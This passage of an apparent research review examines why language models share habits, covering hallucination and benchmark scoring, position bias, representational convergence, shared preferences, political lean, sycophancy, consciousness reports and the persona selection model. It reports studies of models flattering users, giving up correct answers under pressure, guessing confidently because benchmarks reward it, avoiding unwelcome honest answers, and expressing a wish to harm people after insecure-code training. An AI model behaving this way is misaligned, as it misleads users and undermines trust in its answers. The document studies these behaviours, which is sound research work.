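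The theory also implies that a less calibrated model can make fewer errors. Miao and Kearns tested this by fine-tuning small transformers on invented biographies. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40%. But in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. The bound sets a minimum error rate, and doesn't determine how a particular change in training will affect a model above that minimum.

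Other derivations give different reasons for false statements. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model with limited memory will accept some falsehoods even if it has seen every true fact. The bound in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) becomes uninformative, under some of its assumptions, once the corpus is large enough. *Innovation* (2026) replaces it with a bound that depends on how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Removing every fact that appears only once in the training data would therefore probably not eliminate false statements.

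None of this makes errors inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be a poor model of language. Kalai and colleagues give a separate reason why errors persist after tuning. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the other gave partial credit.

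One proposal is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering with 80% confidence scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Confident guessing in tuned models is therefore at least partly an artifact of the reward, although base models' tendency to state falsehoods follows from fitting the training data well.

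### Neglect of the middle of a long text

Some language models find information more reliably at the beginning or end of a long text than in the middle, so their accuracy forms a U when plotted against the information's position. Liu and colleagues described this pattern in 2023 in models such as GPT-3.5, and researchers have since tried to derive it from the architecture.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which *attention* gives each token a weighted average of the tokens' content. A *causal mask* limits this average to the token itself and the tokens before it, so that the model can't use the next token to predict it. In an untrained network the weights are roughly equal, so the first token's average covers only itself, the second's covers two tokens, and the third's covers three.

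With several layers, this gives the first token an advantage. In a text of three tokens, the first layer's output for the third token is an equal mix of all three. For the same token, the second layer averages the three first-layer outputs, each of which already contains some of the first token. Most transformers have *residual connections*, which carry each token's own content past a layer unchanged. The table shows how much each token contributes to the last one. In the bottom row, half of each token's content passes through the residual connection at each layer.

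| Network | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The bottom row is already a shallow U, although the network has learned nothing.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the general formula. Without residual connections, in a long text and a network of *H* layers, the influence of a token at a fraction *x* of the way through is proportional to

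(ln(1/*x*))^(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1)!.

With four layers, a token 1% of the way through the context has about 290 times the influence of a token halfway through. Residual connections add a spike in influence at the last token.

To test the theory, Chowdhury measured how strongly a small change at each position affected the final output of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network. The effect followed a U-shaped curve that closely matched the predicted one. The curve was nearly the same with and without rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding token positions that some researchers had blamed for the effect. Untrained GPT-2 networks also showed the U. Because none of these networks had been trained, training text cannot have caused the pattern.

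But, as Chowdhury acknowledges, the test measures influence, not whether a model can find a fact. In the Qwen2 network, the most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential before training, and about 1,000 times afterwards. The architecture explains why there was a U before training, but the training text may have helped to deepen it.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, trained small attention networks on synthetic data to find the one item among eight that matched a query. When the matching item was equally likely to be anywhere in the training sequences, the networks still favoured early positions, and deeper networks did so more strongly. The networks neglected the middle only when they had position encodings and the matching item appeared more often at both the beginning and the end of the training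 sequences.

The two studies give strong evidence that the architecture causes the preference for the beginning, and weaker evidence that it causes the failure to find facts in the middle. The preference follows from the causal mask and appears even with unbiased data. The failure may also require training text that tends to put important information at the beginning and end, as much human writing does. However, Wu and colleagues' theory leaves out residual connections, so it doesn't rule out that they could produce the full U without biased data. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) includes them and closely matches the influence measured in 30 combinations of trained model and dataset, but that influence reflects the models' training text as well as their design.

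The best-known results come from 2023, so it is unclear how much the newest models still neglect the middle of long inputs. Recent models do have other trouble with position. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that leading models copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones, where nearby characters don't help identify the current place in the string. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3.5 gave empty outputs for 112 repetitive strings but for no random ones. A bias toward probable text would seem to make repetitive strings easier to copy, because a long run of one letter is far more probable than any particular random string. The error suggests a problem with how the network tracks position.

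### Do capable models converge on one picture of the world?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes a much broader argument for intrinsic similarity. It proposes that models' internal representations of texts and images (lists of numbers, like embeddings) become more alike as the models improve, even if their architectures and kinds of training data differ. Photographs and sentences both come from the same world, so a model that gets better at predicting either should end up with a similar statistical picture of it. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

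The study compares which items each model places near each other, because the positions in two models' lists of numbers have no shared meaning and the lists can't be compared directly. It gives 1,024 images to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then finds the ten nearest neighbours of each item in each model. The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. For example, if the models have three of the ten neighbours in common for a picture of a harbour, that picture scores 0.3.

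Language models that predicted text better scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Random choice would give about 0.01, since each set of ten comes from 1,023 other items. The models clearly have something in common, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap to 1 is noise or a real difference.

Later studies suggest that the measure exaggerates the trend. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that deeper and wider networks get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. When the paper corrected for this with a null baseline built from shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. The models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those items differed from model to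 model.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with up to about a million items and found that the link between a model's ability and its score became weaker. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a harbour picture may be the only other picture with a boat, whereas in a large one two models have to agree on much finer distinctions. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link with ability appears only when researchers measure similarity by nearest-neighbour overlap, and the items chosen for the test affect how similar two models seem. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) concludes that what two models share depends on the criterion for calling them alike.

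Shared training data is a further difficulty, because vision and language models both learn largely from the web, where people have already sorted and described the world in similar ways. Two models could both represent harbours as similar to lighthouses because the two occur together on real coastlines, or because people photograph and write about them together. Comparing the vintage model talkie with its modern twin would be a better test. If their representations were as alike as those of two web-trained models of similar ability, shared web pages could not be the main reason for the similarity.

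Even strong convergence would not explain why models write the same things. Two models could represent how time relates to rivers, thieves and other concepts in exactly the same way, and still use different metaphors for it. Tuning can also change what a model writes without changing its knowledge of the world much.

### From the form of a habit to its content

The training objective and the architecture explain a habit's general form well, but they usually don't determine its content. A simple example is *answer bias*, a preference for one answer regardless of the question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some current models have a strong bias toward "yes" and others toward "no". Learning from text may well give every model some such preference, but because this explanation applies equally to all of them, it can't explain why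 their preferences differ.

The training objective doesn't predict that a base model will give one dominant answer. Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text. If 30% of the relevant passages compare time to a river, a perfectly calibrated model that samples from its own probabilities will make that comparison 30% of the time. This counts against the suggestion by Fortier and colleagues that convergence follows from the objective alone. Something else has to make the comparison more common, such as a prompt that elicits one kind of writer's style, a sampling method that removes unlikely tokens, or raters' preference for familiar text.

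A tendency to favour probable text could still help explain the river metaphor, which was common long before language models. It explains the name Elara poorly, because models that simply favoured probable names would give their heroes ordinary ones, and Elara hardly appears in the novels or web fiction that Hamilton and Mimno searched.

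## Values, politics and talk of consciousness: cases still in dispute

People judge a chatbot much more by its apparent values, its politics, its readiness to agree with users and its statements about its own consciousness than by its favourite name. Models from different developers share tendencies in all four areas. The evidence about what causes these tendencies is more contradictory than the evidence about names, partly because researchers disagree about how to measure them.

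### Preferences that models share

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. From each model's choices they estimated a *utility* for every outcome, a number that is higher the more readily the model chooses it. To allow for inconsistent choices, they gave each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

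Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses *x* 84% of the time.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and larger models also had utilities more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data causes this convergence, but they did not test this.

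Some of the convergence may only reflect less noise in the measurements of larger models. Suppose any two models' underlying preferences correlate at 0.8, whatever the models' size. If stable preferences account for only 40% of the variation in small models' measured utilities, the measured correlation between two small models will be 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. If the figure for large models is 95%, their measured correlation will be 0.76, more than double, even though the underlying preferences have not converged. A human sample would also help, since most people would also rather see global poverty fall than receive a kayak.

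The most widely noticed result was that GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparisons between countries with two answer scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others when the scale had no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" for every pair when they added a neutral midpoint. They also found that trivial changes to survey questions, such as reversing the order of the options, often moved models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

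GPT-4o may still favour some lives over others despite its neutral answers. Tuning may have taught it to treat all lives as equal when a neutral answer is allowed, and a tendency that appears only in forced choices is still a measurable regularity. But the result undermines the inference that forced choices reveal values that would guide the model elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this inference by offering models highly ranked outcomes in return for better essays and translations. They concluded that coherent preferences in a choice test are not evidence that those preferences affect behaviour in other contexts.

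*From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that models also make inconsistent moral choices when prompts are reworded. But the shifts are not entirely random. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), pressure repeatedly moved models away from pleasure and exploration and toward security and achieving goals.

Choices that models have to carry out may be a better measure. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' decisions describe their later actions much better than the preferences they state. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then start work on the chosen one. The models ranked ten kinds of question in similar orders, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between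 pairs of models. They favoured explaining concepts and avoided ethical judgements and product recommendations. They agreed less about which industries' tasks to work on, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6.

Nearly every model's favourite questions were those that Wang and colleagues had built from models' own free writing. They call this preference for "leisure" emergent because no obvious training reward explains it. But a language model wrote these questions, while the alternatives were real questions from Quora. The models also preferred well-written questions in general, so the quality of the prose could explain part of the result.

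Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare, so they couldn't tell whether the shared preferences came from pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a small comparison with a base model. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose and one it tends to avoid, and stopped just before the result. In one version, the tasks were a dice puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water. Claude continued the text with the side that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the side that led to the poisoning plan 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, the base model typically gave the two sides about equal probability.

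Tuning therefore introduced this preference, at least in this setting. But developers deliberately train models to refuse requests to poison people, so the experiment is weaker evidence about preferences that nobody seems to have intended, such as an aversion to work on real estate. Testing those preferences would require having the base model choose between ordinary tasks under several prompts, including one that has it write as a helpful expert.

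### Political lean

Several studies have found that chatbots lean left. When Mazeika and colleagues had models compare 150 US policy proposals, most models had similar preferences. Researchers have investigated this political lean more thoroughly than models' general preferences, by both searching the training data and changing it.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples of the data behind open models. Every dataset leaned left, and the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' own. In most cases the correlation was already in the base model. This is the best evidence that the models' lean comes from pretraining. But the study had no right-leaning corpus, so it can't show what stances a model trained on one would have.

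Tuning can override whatever lean the base model has. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took 200 survey questions on which most US Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. They tuned three base models on 11 mixtures, from entirely Republican answers to entirely Democratic ones. Their agreement score is

*D* / (*D* + *R*),

where *D* and *R* are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the Democratic and the Republican majority's answer. After SFT alone, the scores of Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the mixture. On questions that the tuning data covered, the models also exaggerated the majority in the data, though much less when they reasoned before answering.

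In models of this size, changing the tuning data can change a political lean, so by that test the lean is an artifact. This doesn't show whether commercial chatbots got their lean from pretraining or from tuning, because few developers would tune a model on thousands of partisan survey answers.

*Value Drifts* (2025) studied more ordinary tuning and found that SFT largely determines the values a model expresses. Widely used preference datasets hardly change those values, because the preferred and rejected answers express similar ones. When the researchers made the values in those answers differ more, preference training could override the effect of SFT. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues tried to remove a lean, a second round of SFT on balanced answers brought the model back to neutral, but DPO on balanced answers left it close to where it had started.

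The source of a shared political lean may also be data with no political content. Liu and colleagues used politically tuned Llama models to answer mathematics problems and other ordinary questions, then trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers. The small models shifted toward the politics of the models that had written the answers. A political lean could spread this way between developers even if each had removed every political question from their tuning data.

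*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found explicitly political content in about 2% of one dataset about truthfulness and in less than 1% of the others it examined. If training on such data changed a model's politics, searching the data for political text would probably not reveal why.

To separate the causes, a researcher could pretrain two models on corpora with opposite political balances, then tune both on the same answers, written by people rather than chatbots. If the models leaned in opposite directions, the corpus would be a cause. If both leaned left, the shared tuning would be the first cause to investigate.

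### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, even when they are wrong. The usual explanation is that raters like answers that agree with them, so preference training reinforces agreement.

The formula for RLHF shows how this could work. If an answer gets an extra reward *b* for agreeing, and *β* is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(*b*/*β*). When *b* equals *β*, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7, so a model that agreed 20% of the time (odds of one to four) would then agree about 40% of the time.

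*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification and proposes a change to training that would prevent it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provides some direct evidence, reporting that two forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning in a 52-billion-parameter model, while a third showed no clear trend.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this explanation on the checkpoints of three open models. They measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, how often it agreed with a user's stated opinion, and how often its personal advice was too validating, indirect or uncritical. The table gives the rates in percent.

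| Measure and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer: SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Abandons a correct answer: Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandons a correct answer: Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with an opinion: SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Agrees with an opinion: Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
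| Agrees with an opinion: Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Sycophantic advice: SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Sycophantic advice: Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Sycophantic advice: Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases. Every score after SFT was at least 92% of its value after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause.

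The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes sycophancy that the base model already had. Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 21.9 points in total. SFT added 8.0 points and DPO added 2.2, but the reinforcement learning that followed added 11.7. The conclusion is much better supported for advice, where nearly all of the increase came before preference training in all three models.

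Preference training could still be the original cause, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Other models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data. The preferred answers in the preference data also scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy, so this data does push models toward sycophancy, as expected.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies disagree because they measured two different behaviours. The first is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". The researchers measured the log ratio of the model's probability for the correct answer to its probability for the suggested wrong one, and how much the claim lowered it.

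Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the wrong one 20%, so the right answer leads by log 3, or 1.1, in log probability. A tuned model gives them 95% and 1%, a lead of 4.6. A claim that reduces each lead by 1.5 changes only the base model's answer, although it influenced both models equally. Counting changed answers would make the tuned model look less sycophantic when it is only more confident.

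By this measure, every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim had more influence than one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each base model and its finished descendants on four datasets, and the direction agreed in 196 of 200 cases. Next-token prediction could easily produce this deference, because in human writing an answer usually fits the text just before it. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's statement.

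The second habit is giving up an answer after the user objects. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. Every tuned model gave up correct answers more often than its base model at the same confidence. In the Tülu 3 line, the SFT version gave in most often, and DPO reduced the habit. In the OLMo 2 line, each training stage increased it.

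This seems to contradict the first three rows of the table, where base models abandoned correct answers more often than their SFT versions did. But Yang and colleagues used objections that escalated to arguments and citations, while the objection here came with no reason. Base models may defer to text that looks like evidence and ignore a bare objection. The formats also differed: one study used a model to judge free answers, and the other used probabilities from multiple-choice questions.

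Deference to claims in the prompt therefore probably comes from pretraining, while giving in to a bare objection probably comes from tuning. Neither study can identify the original source of the second habit. To do that, researchers would need to tune a base model on answers that people wrote without help from chatbots, and measure its sycophancy before and after training it on human ratings.

Wang and colleagues found that models given a choice of tasks avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not welcome. The effect was 310 Elo points, meaning a model would pick an otherwise similar question without an unwelcome answer about 86% of the time. They suggest that the sycophancy produced by preference training may now take the form of avoiding unwelcome answers instead of flattering users. Without base models for comparison, they couldn't test whether preference training caused this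 avoidance.

### Talk of consciousness

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described conversations between two copies of the model without a set task. The conversations tended to turn to consciousness and then to gratitude and spiritual unity, a pattern Anthropic called "spiritual bliss".

Models from other developers show a milder version of this when they write alone. Wang and colleagues had each of their 20 models write 20 essays on any subject. Another model labelled 336 of the 400 essays (84%) "contemplative", and common themes included memory, attention, silence and stillness. When the models could use a computer and the web instead, they chose different activities. Some drew fractals, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The contemplative mood may therefore be specific to free writing. The essays also don't replicate the Claude conversations, in which each copy's reply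 could push the other further in the same direction.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models by directing them to attend to their own cognitive activity. The models then reliably gave first-person reports of experience. In the control conditions, including one that introduced ideas about consciousness directly, they almost always denied having experiences. The descriptions they gave in the self-referential condition were also more alike across model families than the answers in any control condition.

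The models may be imitating human writing. People who follow instructions to focus on their own attention, as in meditation, usually describe an experience, and a good predictor of human text would do the same. This could also explain why raising the topic of consciousness did not have the same effect. Models can also imitate science fiction. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal, Claude completed the text by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover.

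A second interpretation is that the reports come from the character that tuning gives a model. Developers can train a model to deny having feelings, to sound cheerful or to give a set answer about its uncertain status, and Marks and colleagues discuss all three options. On this interpretation, the denials in the control conditions are as much a trained habit as the reports, and the self-referential prompt may work simply by moving the model away from the situations where it learned to deny experience.

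The third reading is that the reports reflect something internal. Its best support is that a particular kind of processing produced the reports while talk about consciousness did not, and that the paper found them "mechanistically gated", meaning mechanisms inside the model control whether they appear. But imitation also has internal mechanisms, so finding one doesn't show that a report is accurate. The paper says its findings are not direct evidence of consciousness.

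These readings can each be partly true, because a model could use borrowed human language to report a real internal state. To test whether its reports are accurate, researchers could change the model's internal activity in a way the prompt doesn't reveal and see whether the reports change to match. A match would show that the model can report on some of its own processing, but not that it feels anything.

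The training tests would address the first two readings. Giving the self-referential prompt to base models would show whether they produce the reports without tuning. Talkie's base version was trained on text from before 1931, which contains almost nothing about chatbots but plenty of religious and mystical writing. A more demanding test would train a model on a corpus with all discussion of inner experience removed, though removing it would be very hard because so much fiction consists of it. If the model still described an inner life, imitation would be a much less plausible explanation.

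### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues offer one explanation that could cover all four habits. In their *persona selection model*, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Tuning then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. They say the idea is not new and are unsure how complete the account is.

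The theory treats each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose the model, before tuning, gives a 90% probability to the Assistant being competent and well-meaning, 9% to it being careless and 1% to it being malicious. Suppose also that these characters would write insecure code in 1%, 30% and 50% of cases, respectively. By Bayes' rule, one example of insecure code changes the probabilities to 22%, 66% and 12%, so the malicious character becomes 12 times as likely as before.

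This would explain why models trained to write insecure code have expressed a wish to harm people. It also predicts that the effect will disappear if the user asks for insecure code, since writing it on request is not a sign of malice. Experiments have confirmed this prediction.

On this theory, models may share preferences because developers all select a similar character, a helpful professional, from similar web text. Wang and colleagues found that models dislike tedious work, possibly because people do. A model's political lean would likewise be the lean of the kind of person who writes like an assistant. In both cases, a base model should show the tuned model's preferences when prompted to write as such a person, and show them less when prompted to write as someone else.

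Sycophancy fits the theory less well. An obliging character should give in when someone objects without giving a reason, but the base models that Yao and colleagues tested mostly did not, even in a chat format. Defenders of the theory could reply that the format alone did not evoke the Assistant. A fairer test would first show the base model several conversations with an obliging assistant. If the base model still kept its answers and its tuned version gave them up, tuning would have added something that selection doesn't explain.

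Talk of consciousness fits the theory easily, since most characters in human writing describe themselves as conscious. Claude's references to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why people crave sugar are hard to explain otherwise. But Anthropic's shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, acknowledges that some human-like behaviour, such as responding warmly, comes from deliberate training. A warm tone is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than a claim to have ancestors.

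The theory's main weakness is that almost any trait belongs to some character in the training text. Marks and colleagues say that behaviour very unlike any human's or fictional character's would count against it. Yet when Claude Haiku 4.5 first denied and then affirmed that 3 + 5 = 8, they suggested that the model was failing to simulate a consistent character. If failed simulation can explain any odd behaviour, no behaviour can refute the theory. To avoid this, researchers would have to record how the base model predicts an assistant would behave, then tune the model and check whether its behaviour moves towards that prediction.

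The coin-flip result is also hard to explain with the simplest version of the theory, because Claude's preference appeared in text written in the user's voice, where it was not playing the Assistant. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations. The Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, or the tuned model may have acquired preferences of its own that no character accounts for. They also expect that much more reinforcement learning could make the theory less accurate, since such training can create goal-directed behaviour without human examples.

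Even if the theory is right, the character need not come from human writing. Recent pretraining data contains many conversations with earlier chatbots, and Marks and colleagues think that these already influence the characters that newer models adopt. Different developers may then be selecting the same Assistant because the first widely used chatbots defined it, along with whatever politics, sycophancy and way of talking about consciousness those chatbots got from their tuning. Comparing base models with training cutoffs before and after ChatGPT's release would test this. If only the later models produced this character when prompted to write as an AI assistant, earlier chatbots would be its likely source.
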